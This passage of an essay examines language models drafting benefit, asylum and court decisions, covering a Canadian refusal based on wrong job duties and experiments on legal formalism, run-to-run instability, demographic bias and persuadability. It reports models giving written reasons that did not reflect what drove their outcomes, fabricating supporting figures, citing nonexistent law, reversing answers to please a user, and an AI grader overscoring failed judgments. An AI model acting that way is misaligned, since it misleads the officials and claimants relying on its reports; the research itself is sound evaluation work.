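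The evaluation describes its measure of quality as the result of quality assessments, which probably means the share of decisions that passed review. The barristers seem to have misread this, because their opinion criticises the department for judging quality only by whether the two groups reached similar outcomes. Their stronger criticism is that the department should have tested whether the summaries contained the material facts.

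They also suggest a different tool, an index of the transcript paragraphs where, for example, the claimant describes torture. An index could miss a paragraph too, but a caseworker using it would have to read the claimant's own words and might come across the omitted passage nearby.

### The refusal of Kémy Adé

In February 2026, Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. She was a postdoctoral fellow and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario. According to an advice column in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), the refusal letter said that her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed.

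The duties in the letter were "wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting". Adé had never done any of this work or listed it in her application. The Toronto Star first reported the story in March, and Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026) retells it in detail, although its headline gets her nationality wrong.

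A disclaimer at the bottom of the letter said that generative AI had supported the processing of the application. The Toronto Star believed this was the first time the department had mentioned generative AI in a refusal. *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a summary by haroldbasset on the technology site Slashdot, reports that the disclaimer also said an officer had verified all generated content and that the AI was not used to make or recommend a decision. When the story came out, the department repeated that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no part in it.

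That may be literally true, but it doesn't help much. The officer had to compare Adé's duties with those of the occupation she claimed. Once the file wrongly described Adé, an immunologist, as wiring control panels, refusal was the correct decision on those facts, even without a recommendation from the AI. The claim that an officer verified the content is harder to accept. The error was very easy to catch, since the officer only had to look at the job described in the application. Automation bias may explain the lapse, but the officer may also never have made the comparison.

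Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, believes that the AI "hallucinated" her job description. But Canada gives each occupation a code, and Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration advice site, reports that the refusal referred to a completely different code from the one Adé had used. The duties also read like a real job description. The model may have invented them, or it may have copied them from another applicant's file or from the entry for the wrong code. An officer could have made the same copying mistake without AI.

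The department does not appear to have published an explanation, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the model invented the duties, the department needs to check the generated text against the application more carefully. If they came from another file, the department has mixed up two people's records, and the other person's application may wrongly describe research in immunology.

The department reopened the file after Vukelic asked it to reconsider. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that the department later said officers may not use generative AI tools when deciding an application. That rule is consistent with the disclaimer only if preparing the facts for an officer doesn't count as part of deciding. According to Law360 Canada, Canadian courts have so far accepted processing software where an officer remains responsible for the final decision.

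Adé could challenge the refusal because the letter listed the false duties, which she knew were not hers. A claimant in Britain whose summary leaves out part of her interview has no such clue, because she never sees the summary and the refusal letter may not mention the missing fact.

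## How a language model applies an open-textured standard

Suppose the machine draft in the warehouse case gets every fact right, including the blocked fire exit, the near miss, both accounts of the complaints and the hotline the worker never called. The model still has to determine whether those facts gave her good cause to quit, and Nevada's statute provides little guidance on how to do that.

### From the facts to "good cause"

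A referee would start by working out which factors count. Because DETR asks whether the worker had a reasonable alternative to quitting, the factors probably include how dangerous the warehouse was, whether the employer knew, and whether anything short of quitting would have helped. A model can mistakenly apply a factor from another state's law, since its training data probably contains rulings from across the country. If the draft includes whether she complained in writing, a busy referee may not check whether Nevada requires a written complaint, because the factor sounds like ordinary legal caution.

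Next, the referee matches facts to factors, deciding, for example, whether telling a shift supervisor counts as telling the employer, or whether a telephone hotline is a real alternative when the danger is a blocked exit on tonight's shift. It is easy to get timing wrong at this step. Suppose the employer hired three people the week after she quit. A draft might cite those hires as proof that the staffing problem was temporary, but she couldn't have known about them when she had to decide.

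Then the referee compares earlier cases. A draft could cite the Nevada Supreme Court's ruling against the man who walked out over a new way of choosing shifts, since the warehouse worker also left over a change in how her employer ran shifts. A search tool that looks for similar passages may return that ruling just because the words overlap. But her complaint, unlike his, was about a fire exit rather than scheduling. To see why the difference matters, the referee has to ask what the court thought was missing from his case.

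Weighing is the hardest step to check. One referee might think a blocked fire exit so serious that the worker's single spoken complaint was enough. Another might think she should at least have made a phone call before giving up her income. Nevada law assigns no weights, so both views may be lawful. A draft typically covers this step with a phrase like "on balance", which doesn't show whether any weighing took place.

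The referee then reaches a conclusion and justifies it. A model may generate the outcome before the reasons, though a reader would assume the reverse. If the template puts the outcome at the top of the letter, the model generates "denied" first and then reasons that fit it. Newer models usually generate some working beforehand, so the order on the page matters less. Either way, there are good reasons for both outcomes. "She left without trying the hotline that her employer provided for safety complaints" supports a denial. "She told the person in charge of the shift, and the exit stayed blocked" supports an award. Both sentences are accurate, and a referee who read only one would probably find it convincing.

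Legal reasons are supposed to form a chain, each supporting the next. In Pesch's example, a data protection authority fines a company because it had no legal basis for using someone's data, because the consent was invalid, because the consent box was already ticked. In the warehouse case, the worker loses because she had a reasonable alternative, because a call to the hotline would have got the exit cleared. If a call would have changed nothing, the denial is unsupported. Pesch is concerned that a model works from statistical relationships between words rather than the causal relationships the law relies on. A model can generate the whole chain because rulings often contain such chains, whether or not a call would actually have got the exit cleared.

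### The war crimes appeal

Researchers can test which facts affect a decision by changing one fact at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. A draft's wording can't show this. The legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn ran such an experiment with 31 United States federal judges, and later with 91 law students. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

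The case was an appeal at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A lower court had convicted a general of aiding and abetting atrocities committed by an army he had supplied. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant's character. Half the participants received an earlier ruling that specific direction was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction, and the other half received a ruling that it was necessary, which favoured reversing it. The defendant was either remorseful and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or unrepentant and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. His character was meant to be legally irrelevant.

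Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, using rounded figures calculated from the published differences.

| Version of the case | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent points to upholding | 65% | 92% | 98% |
| Precedent points to reversing | 86% | 60% | 76% |
| Remorseful defendant | 56% | 77% | 90% |
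| Unrepentant defendant | 93% | 77% | 84% |

The judges were much harder on the unrepentant defendant, while the students and GPT-4o treated the two men about equally. The students and GPT-4o upheld the conviction more often when precedent supported it. The judges did the opposite, though with only 31 of them that may be chance. Lawyers call the students' approach formalism, because they followed the legal materials and ignored everything else. Legal realism is the view that judges also respond to morality, policy and sympathy, whatever they write in their opinions.

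Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was a competent formalist. It followed precedent more closely than the judges, but in about three-quarters of the runs where the precedent pointed to reversal, it upheld the conviction anyway. They suspect that it leans towards upholding decisions in general, because appeal courts uphold most decisions and the training data would reflect that. The same lean could affect unemployment appeals, because most workers who quit are refused benefits at first, at least in Oregon. A model that leaned towards the usual outcome would seem to apply the law well in most cases, but it would decide wrongly against the minority of workers who had good cause.

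Posner and Saran then reran the case on six newer models at two temperature settings each, and on GPT-4o at two further temperatures. In 12 of the 14 reruns, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. But in four of the eight reruns that used the complete documents, the defendant's character affected the outcome, once in the opposite direction from its effect on the judges. GPT-4o had worked from summaries of the longest documents, and Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries removed the cues about character. That explanation doesn't fit their design very well, because the details about the defendant's character were only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

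### Reasons that do not match the cause

The most useful results for reviewers of drafts come from attempts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. In one, the researchers told it to consider how sympathetic the defendant was. GPT-4o then mentioned the remorseful man's reconciliation work in its written reasons but dismissed it, and his character still had no measurable effect. Precedent also stopped affecting the outcomes, but GPT-4o still cited it in 89 per cent of the written reasons, so anyone reading one of those rulings would have thought that precedent had settled the case.

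In another attempt, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o which legal philosophy to apply, such as formalism or realism. They tried five philosophies on the version with the remorseful defendant and a precedent for upholding, and GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time. Under the realist instruction, its reasons shifted to the practical realities of modern warfare, but the result was the same. They also asked for a decision without reasons, and the outcomes were broadly the same.

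Finally, they asked GPT-4o to say, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been right. The defendant's character now affected its answers, but in the opposite direction to the judges' preference. GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction of the remorseful man. None of the reasons mentioned sympathy.

Judges' written reasons, like GPT-4o's, are weak evidence of what drove their decisions. No judge mentioned sympathy either, although the judges upheld the unrepentant man's conviction far more often than the remorseful man's. Three judges wrote reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they had entered, a mistake GPT-4o never made.

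An agency can run a model again on the same file with one fact removed, but it can't ask a referee to hear the same appeal as if for the first time. If the draft in the warehouse case denies benefits because the worker never called the hotline, a tester can remove the hotline from the file and generate the draft again. If the new draft also denies benefits, but now because she complained only once, the hotline was not essential to the outcome, and a referee should be suspicious of both explanations.

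### A rule and a standard on the same facts

The war crimes case tested whether people and models follow a precedent, but it did not compare a rule with a standard. Klerman and Spamann made that comparison by giving 61 federal judges a car accident case, and Posner and Saran (2026) repeated it with GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism*.

In the experiment's scenario, a woman is badly injured in a crash while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Participants had to decide whether Nebraska or Kansas law applied. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law, as it stood at the time of the original experiment, capped such damages at $250,000. Half of the versions were set in a Wyoming court, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The others were set in South Dakota, where the court must choose the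 state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. This open-textured standard comes with a list of factors, including where the injury happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. The experiment treated the state where both friends lived as the correct answer under the standard.

The friends always lived in one of the two states and crashed in the other, so the rule and the standard gave opposite results. The researchers also varied which friend was more likeable.

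The judges reached the expected answer 52 per cent of the time, about the same as a coin toss. Under the rule, 10 of 13 reached it, compared with 22 of 48 under the standard, but so few judges applied the rule that the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more likeable friend.

| Model | Expected answers |
|---|---|
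| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1's failure is the most instructive, because it gave the expected answer every time under the standard and never under the rule. Posner and Saran suggest that it favoured the law of the state where the friends lived, whatever the court's own law required. An evaluation that included only the South Dakota cases would have given GPT-4.1 a perfect score for applying a standard. An agency could make the same mistake if it tests a drafting tool on past appeals and most of them happen to favour the outcome the tool produces anyway.

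The errors in GPT-4o's reasons match the steps in the warehouse case. All 21 of its wrong rulings came under the standard, in cases where the expected answer would have imposed the cap. In 12 of them, GPT-4o treated the friends as living in different states because the driver had moved to South Dakota after the crash, although what counts is where they lived at the time of the crash. In six, it mentioned a Hawaii case about a New York couple that resembled this one only on the surface. In seven, it brought up the cap itself, for example by noting that Nebraska law would compensate the victim more fully. Of the 17 judges who made the same wrong choice, nine also relied on the driver's later residence, but none mentioned the Hawaii case or the cap.

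GPT-5's perfect score under the standard may be less impressive than it looks. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard had only one right answer. The legal text in the file says that the state where both parties live is "likely" to be the right one, and the sources allow a court to depart from it for several reasons, including its view of which state has the better law. One judge chose Kansas because the crash, the car rental and the woman's long treatment were all there, and thought the shared home state trivial by comparison. That judge was wrong about why the driver had lived in Nebraska, but the argument is a reasonable use of the legal considerations. If such answers are lawful, the judges made fewer errors than their 52 per cent score suggests. GPT-5 treated the list of considerations as a rule in all 100 of its answers.

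Some decision-makers would welcome a model that follows precedent, because following a settled line of cases gives the parties some certainty. The two South Dakota precedents in the file, for example, both applied the law of the shared home state. Nevada has no such line of cases on unsafe workplaces, so a model that turned "exhaust reasonable recourse" into "call the hotline first" would be making up a rule.

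### An examination for adjudicators

Writing a full decision is a broader task than choosing between two states, because it also requires finding the right provisions and explaining how they apply. Poland's National Appeal Chamber, a tribunal that decides disputes about public contracts, selects its members with an examination that tests these skills. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 examination to GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, under the candidates' time limits. Unlike the human candidates, each model could search a database of procurement law, commentary and past rulings.

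The first paper had 50 multiple-choice questions. The second set out the facts of a dispute and asked for a written judgment. The official examiners marked the judgments out of 100, with a pass mark of 50 and automatic failure for any fundamental error. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the correct legal analysis and had it mark the judgments against the same criteria.

| | Multiple choice | Judgment, marked by examiners | Judgment, marked by GPT-4o |
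|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 70% | 8 | 85 |

Claude's multiple-choice score is misleadingly low because access limits allowed it to answer only 30 questions in time. It got 20 of those right.

All three judgments failed. They scored zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions because they cited nonexistent articles or applied real ones to the wrong point. GPT-4o gave each 28 out of 30 on the same criterion. GPT-4.1 went wrong at the first step by confusing what a bidder had offered with the documents supporting the offer, so it wrote about a problem that wasn't in the case. Claude's result was largely correct and would have passed a comparison of outcomes alone, but its reasons were contradictory.

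At first glance, the judgments looked legally sound to the examiners. One comment on GPT-4.1's work was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". A referee reviewing many drafts has less time to read each one carefully than an examination board with three scripts.

The models did far better on the formal questions that come before the merits, such as when the appeal arrived, what fee the appellant paid and whether the other side received a copy. On 101 past cases, GPT-4.1 extracted this information with about 98 per cent accuracy. An ordinary program then calculated the deadline and assembled the text. The same approach would work well for Nevada's 11-day limit, and the referee would still decide whether there was good cause.

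The examination has weaknesses as evidence. Each model wrote only one judgment on one case, and the examiners probably knew that they were marking machines. Their reported comments also conflict, because they faulted Claude for naming one adjudicator when the case needed three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case needed one. The models are also several generations old. GPT-4.1 tied for last in the car accident experiment, which GPT-5 completed without an error, so a current model might well pass the examination. Karp and colleagues don't report a later attempt.

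### Whether closer adherence to law is an improvement

Many lawyers would object to a machine-drafted decision on good cause even if the model could pass the Polish examination. They argue that a standard exists so that a person will look at the individual case. German law requires an authority to consider every circumstance that matters to the case, and Pesch describes a similar duty in European Union law. Under a related common-law doctrine, an agency may adopt a policy on how to use its discretion, but an official who applies the policy without considering whether the case calls for an exception has "fettered" that discretion and acted unlawfully.

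The legal aid agency in the Australian state of New South Wales sets fixed limits on income and assets but allows exceptions. *Legal aid eligibility and court outcomes* (2026) explains that the agency may refuse aid to someone under the limits who seems able to pay a lawyer, perhaps with undeclared income or help from relatives. It may also grant aid to someone over the limits after looking at their finances as a whole. An official who only compared the figures with the limits would get most files right but would not be doing the job properly, because the job includes considering these exceptions.

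*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the right to a hearing is worth little unless the decision-maker is open to persuasion. Where the law leaves two defensible answers, it entrusts the choice to a particular person, and people expect that person to make it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) criticises judges who consult a model about the meaning of a contested word for assuming that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* recounts one such case, in which an American appeal judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

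The experiments give this side some support. GPT-5 never used the discretion that the South Dakota standard probably allows. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time when instructed to reason as a realist. Instructing it to consider sympathy changed its outcomes, but only by weakening the effect of precedent, and the defendant's character still made no measurable difference. So an agency can't assume that a line in the prompt about individual circumstances will have the intended effect. Older models sometimes departed from the expected answer in ways that look like concern for the victim, but an agency could hardly rely on that either.

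Supporters of machine drafting reply that weighing factors is a skill that agencies can test. They can also point out how badly the judges did. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that if an agency decided its cases through one or a few specialised systems, it could evaluate and correct them more rigorously than it can human adjudicators. A court-ordered correction would improve every later case, whereas today it usually fixes only one. However, the article mainly concerns high-volume decisions with fairly little discretion, which describes benefit formulas better than good cause. A central system would also repeat an uncorrected mistake in every case.

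Posner and Saran mostly think that closer adherence to law would not make decisions better. GPT-4o decided like a law student, and they argue that it must be a worse judge than professionals unless students make better judges than professionals. They suggest that human judges depart from formal law to avoid unjust results, and that this flexibility helps the public accept the legal system. They would limit AI judges to disputes that rules can settle mechanically, with human review.

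The argument from students is weaker than it looks, because students could be worse judges in general and still be better at reading an unfamiliar file and applying the precedent in it. The judges' mistakes also don't look much like wisdom. Of the 26 judges who departed from the expected answer under the South Dakota standard, 14 got the date wrong when working out where the parties lived. Two judges in the Wyoming versions did seem to be pursuing justice, since they openly invoked a public policy exception to avoid the cap, but such judges were rare. And if a referee treated likeable claimants as the judges treated the remorseful general, less likeable claimants would have good reason to complain.

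Posner and Saran also discuss an older study of bail in New York, where the law told judges to consider only whether the defendant would flee. A statistical model, not a language model, predicted flight so much better than the judges that it could have cut jailing by about 42 per cent with no increase in crime. The judges had also been considering the seriousness of the charge, which the law excluded. Following the law more closely was an improvement there, at least for the people who would have stayed out of jail. But the bail law had a single measurable aim, which the good cause standard lacks, and nobody can check later whether a worker had good cause.

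Two further objections don't depend on test scores. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it accurately predicted what a good human judge would decide, because the prediction would come from correlations in legal texts. No experiment can refute this, and accuracy will not satisfy someone who thinks a litigant is owed a judgement made for the right reasons. The objection has less force against an AI draft, provided that the referee who signs it has reasons of their own. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), on child welfare, finds that models do not reproduce the discussion and repeated revision through which caseworkers reach decisions. It concludes that any tool should be built around the caseworker's discretion. That is a sensible precaution where the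 facts keep changing, but a different process does not necessarily produce worse decisions.

The experiments also didn't test whether decision-makers use personal details when they are legally relevant, which is what matters most for good cause. In both experiments, the personal details were meant to sway the decision-maker, who should have ignored them. In an unemployment appeal, such details are often part of the legal test. A worker whose post-traumatic stress disorder makes a loud workplace unbearable may have good cause when a colleague in the same workplace does not. A model that ignored everything personal could have scored perfectly in both experiments but would get that worker's case wrong. To test for this, researchers could give models and referees the warehouse file, add a relevant detail to half of the copies, such as an old injury that would stop the worker from getting out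 quickly in a fire, and see whose decisions changed.

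## Whether like cases get like drafts

Suppose a second worker quit the same warehouse crew on the same evening for the same reasons, and her appeal rests on the same evidence. If one wins and the other loses, somebody has a fair complaint, whatever "good cause" means. An agency can check for this unfairness without knowing the right answer by running one file through the drafting tool several times. It can keep the file unchanged, alter a legally irrelevant detail, or replace one side's written argument with a better or worse one.

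### The same file twice

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tests whether language models give the same answer when asked the same legal question repeatedly. It compares them to James Shull, a Virginia judge whom the state's Supreme Court removed from the bench after he settled a hard custody dispute by tossing a coin. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge dissented, because a split suggests that competent lawyers could go either way. They used OpenAI's o1 model to reduce each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. They then asked three models which party should win, 20 times per question, with the temperature at 0.

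Stability here means the share of runs that give the most common answer. If 14 of 20 runs favour one party, stability is 70 per cent. A model counts as unstable on a question if even one run differs from the rest. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent.

At temperature 0, a model should produce the same text from the same input. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suspect that tiny rounding differences explain why it sometimes doesn't. These differences depend on the server and the order in which it adds numbers, and they could change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

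A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed because the competing interests were weighted differently. A referee could therefore receive a well-reasoned draft with no sign that another run would have reached the opposite result.

The percentages partly exaggerate the problem, because a question counts as unstable even if 19 of 20 runs agree, when two of the 20 picked at random would differ only one time in ten. They also partly understate it. A model that departs from its usual answer once in every 50 runs would still give the same answer in all 20 runs about two times in three, and the question would then count as stable.

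Later models are more consistent. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro never varied in Posner and Saran's car accident case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, by Suttle and Lillis, reports a harder test using 15 split appeal decisions, in which the models saw only the facts and the legal question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer in 97 per cent of runs, GPT-5.1 in 93 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 92 per cent. Newer models may do better, but in the hardest cases the answer still depended partly on chance.

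Stability also doesn't show whether independent decision-makers would agree. Posner and Saran accept a critic's point that repeated runs are more like asking one person again than polling a group of judges.

A model may produce the same outcome each time but different reasons for it. *The Stability Trap* (2026) tested models on a non-legal task, checking whether texts followed instructions. The verdicts were more than 99 per cent stable, but the word counts given to support them were made up and varied between runs, such as 185 in one and 192 in another. If the same thing happened in Nevada, one warehouse worker might be told that she lost because she never called the hotline, and the other because she complained only once. They would then have to prepare different appeals even though their cases were identical.

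### Changes that should not matter

*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) sets out a standard for the second test. A decision should change when a legally relevant fact changes, and stay the same when someone alters the claimant's ethnicity, rephrases the file or adds a reference to a statute that doesn't apply. An agency needs to check both requirements, because a model that denied every claim would meet the second but not the first.

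The experiment closest to benefits work is *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026). Lukk wrote 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, varying the cause of the hardship and the applicant's name, to suggest race and gender. Fourteen models rated the requests one at a time, ranked them in groups, or divided $10,000 among the applicants.

Names had small effects, and the direction depended on the task. Models rated Black applicants 0.09 points higher than white ones on a five-point scale, but ranked Asian applicants slightly below white ones when comparing requests side by side. When the requests in a group were identical except for names, most models split the money equally. When Lukk disguised the test by mixing different stories, the average gap between white and other applicants rose from $36 to $121. The models may have split the money equally in the undisguised version because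 they detected a test of bias, but equal shares are also the right answer when requests are identical.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) checked whether the same pattern appears in hiring, lending and medical triage. It tested five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each domain had 12 profiles, combined with 40 names. Across 40,726 requests, the models rated profiles, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four.

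Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons between groups. About two of these would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold, so they corrected for the number of comparisons, and no difference remained significant. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, on a base rate of 56 per cent. The study could detect fairly small effects, because when they added an artificial disparity of 0.5 rank positions to the triage results, their method recovered 0.48. It was less sensitive in lending and triage rankings, where it could have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's.

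The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic effect the researchers measured. In one extra test, Black applicants at first seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the researchers had attached the two groups to different applications. The gap disappeared once they matched the applications. An agency could make the same mistake if it compared raw outcomes between groups of real claimants.

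These results are reassuring about names, at least for these models, but a name is a weak clue, and an agency file contains much stronger ones, such as an interpreter's presence or a claimant's own writing. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) compared how people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between hypothetical immigrants. Both models penalised poor English much more heavily than people did, partly because they reacted more strongly to almost everything, including education. Relative to the credit given for a college degree, GPT-4's penalty for broken English was about twice as large as people's, while its penalty for using an interpreter was about the same. These are old models, and they were asked for a preference rather than to apply a legal test. But asylum claimants often speak through interpreters or in a second language, so it is more important to test a drafting tool for asylum decisions on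 how it treats these claimants than to test it again on names.

Dialect is a similar clue. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that models' decisions about people followed common human prejudices about dialect speakers, both when the prompt labelled someone a dialect speaker and when it only included text in dialect.

Research on sentencing is less reassuring than the work on names. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on facts from Chinese criminal cases, changing one of 65 details that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's gender or the judge's age. At temperature 0, more than 15 per cent of cases on average got a different sentence after a change. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. But 14 of the 15 models tested at that setting also showed systematic bias, which often matched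 what researchers had found in human courts. Where gender made a difference, women generally got lighter sentences. Defendants with rural household registration tended to get heavier ones.

The models were mostly small or mid-sized, and their sentences were off by more than five years on average. But the models that came closest to the courts' actual sentences tended to show more bias, perhaps because they had learned the courts' habits along with the law.

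All these experiments measured scores, choices or sentences. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) measured the text itself, which is more relevant to drafting. Rickman took real care records for 617 older people in London, made a male and a female version of each, and had models summarise both. Meta's Llama 3 treated men and women alike. Google's Gemma used about 5 per cent more words on physical health in the men's summaries. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and the woman had "health complications". In another pair, the man had a "complex medical history", while the woman's summary mentioned that she lived in a town house.

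Gemma rarely invented anything. It mostly left out or softened the women's conditions. Both models are small and date from 2024, and one of them passed, which suggests that the problem is avoidable. But the two models behaved quite differently even though they came out within months of each other, so an agency has to test its own tool.

The largest effects in Lukk's experiment came from the cause of an applicant's hardship and whether they had started treatment, not from race or gender. Applicants whose hardship came from outside, such as a layoff after weak sales, received $469 more on average than those who had caused it themselves, for instance by quitting to look for better work. Those who had caused it themselves received $691 more than applicants with a stigmatised cause, such as drinking. Applicants with a stigmatised cause received $795 more if they said they had started treatment.

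Eligibility for unemployment benefits can depend on why somebody left a job, so a model that takes the reason into account may be applying the law correctly. But if a benefit depends only on income and illness, a model that treats drinkers less generously is adding a condition that the legislature left out. Swapping names would not reveal this, because the model treats all drinkers equally harshly.

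### The same case with a better advocate

The third test is harder to score, because a decision-maker is supposed to respond to arguments. But if the warehouse worker would win with a lawyer and lose without one on the same facts, the result depends on what she can afford.

Suttle and Lillis measured this with 15 split decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, for a total of 1,200 arguments. Twenty set-ups, covering large and small models with more or less reasoning, acted as judges. They included every advocate except GPT-4o. In each trial, the judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side from two different advocates.

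Because each advocate argued either side at random, a judge that paid no attention to advocacy would let each win half the time. Suttle and Lillis therefore define persuadability for a pair of advocates as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the score is (75 − 25) / 200, or 0.25. Zero means that advocacy made no difference, and 0.5 means that one advocate always won.

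Every judge was persuadable. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won on average between 58 and about 70 per cent of the time. For the most unequal pair, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the figure ranged from 63 to just over 90 per cent. The table shows six of the set-ups, and its first column gives the scores as win rates for advocates who had seen only the facts and the legal question.

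| Model acting as judge | Wins by stronger advocate, most unequal pair | Result changes when arguments swap places | Usual answer with no arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 97% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 90% | 16% | 92% |
| Magistral Small | 72% | 38% | 71% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 72% |

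For Gemini, the last two columns come from version 3.1, because Google had withdrawn the earlier one.

GPT-5 nano changed its answer in 58 per cent of trials when the two arguments swapped places. It probably couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one and was deciding more or less at random, which would explain why it looks the most independent in the first column. To check this, Suttle and Lillis showed the judges only an argument against their first answer. GPT-5 nano switched 82 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7 per cent, so Gemini's resistance seems to come from a settled answer to the case.

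They conclude that the order of arguments affects all the models, beyond ordinary variation between runs. The effect is clear for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but doubtful for Gemini. Swapping the order changed 11 per cent of Gemini's results, but a model that gives its usual answer 92 per cent of the time can give different answers in up to 15 per cent of pairs of runs. The swap changed 18 per cent of Claude's results, where the same calculation gives at most 6 per cent. An agency that always puts the employer's submission first could be favouring one side without knowing it.

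The Claude models were also more easily swayed when the opposing argument came up in conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11 per cent of trials when it saw the argument on its own, but in 55 per cent when the prompt also included its earlier answer and presented the argument as a user's reply. Models trained to be helpful tend to agree with the person they are talking to. If a referee could discuss a draft with the tool, a mild objection might be enough to reverse it.

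This would matter less if the better advocates won by finding better law, and there is some evidence that they do. When one copy of an advocate was given the real lawyers' arguments and argued against a copy that was not, the better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. But two law graduates who compared the arguments did not rate GPT-4o's as poorly as the judges did. The graduates are a weak standard, since they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, barely more than chance. Still, the judges were responding to something in the arguments that these two readers did not value, possibly style.

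The study includes no human judges for comparison, and Suttle and Lillis don't claim to know how persuadable a judge should be. Good lawyers presumably win more often before human judges too. The study's cases were also close appeals, unlike most unemployment claims.

A claimant without a lawyer may get a different draft because she includes facts that don't matter. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) imitated this habit by surrounding legal questions with irrelevant descriptions of scenery. Even this padding seemed to affect the models' answers, and real letters contain distractions that look more relevant. Nevada's referees must develop the facts themselves, which partly protects a worker who argues badly, but a tool that works only from the transcript can't ask her what she meant.

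### One shared model or many referees

People are also far from consistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), the best-known study of American asylum decisions, found that Colombian applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5 per cent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another. The two judges heard different cases, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Experiments largely remove that doubt. In the car accident experiment, the judges split almost evenly under the South Dakota standard.

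Human adjudicators can also make more errors in one group's cases than in others. In *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar*, Rehaag (2026) examined nearly 29,000 published Canadian refugee decisions. Among people who claimed more than a year after arriving, refusals were more likely to be overturned on appeal or review if the claim was based on gender or sexual orientation. This suggests that adjudicators misjudge these claims more often than other late claims, though published decisions may not be typical and a reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was a refugee.

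The argument for a shared model is that if every referee in an office starts from a draft by the same model with the same instructions, the warehouse worker's chances depend less on who hears her appeal. This works only to the extent that referees follow the drafts, and most of the old variation returns if they rewrite freely. But referees who sign every draft also approve the model's mistakes.

Those mistakes would be the same in every case. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gives an extreme example from genetics, where models chose the same genes run after run, and sometimes none of those genes were on the correct list. An invented example shows how this could happen in an appeals office.

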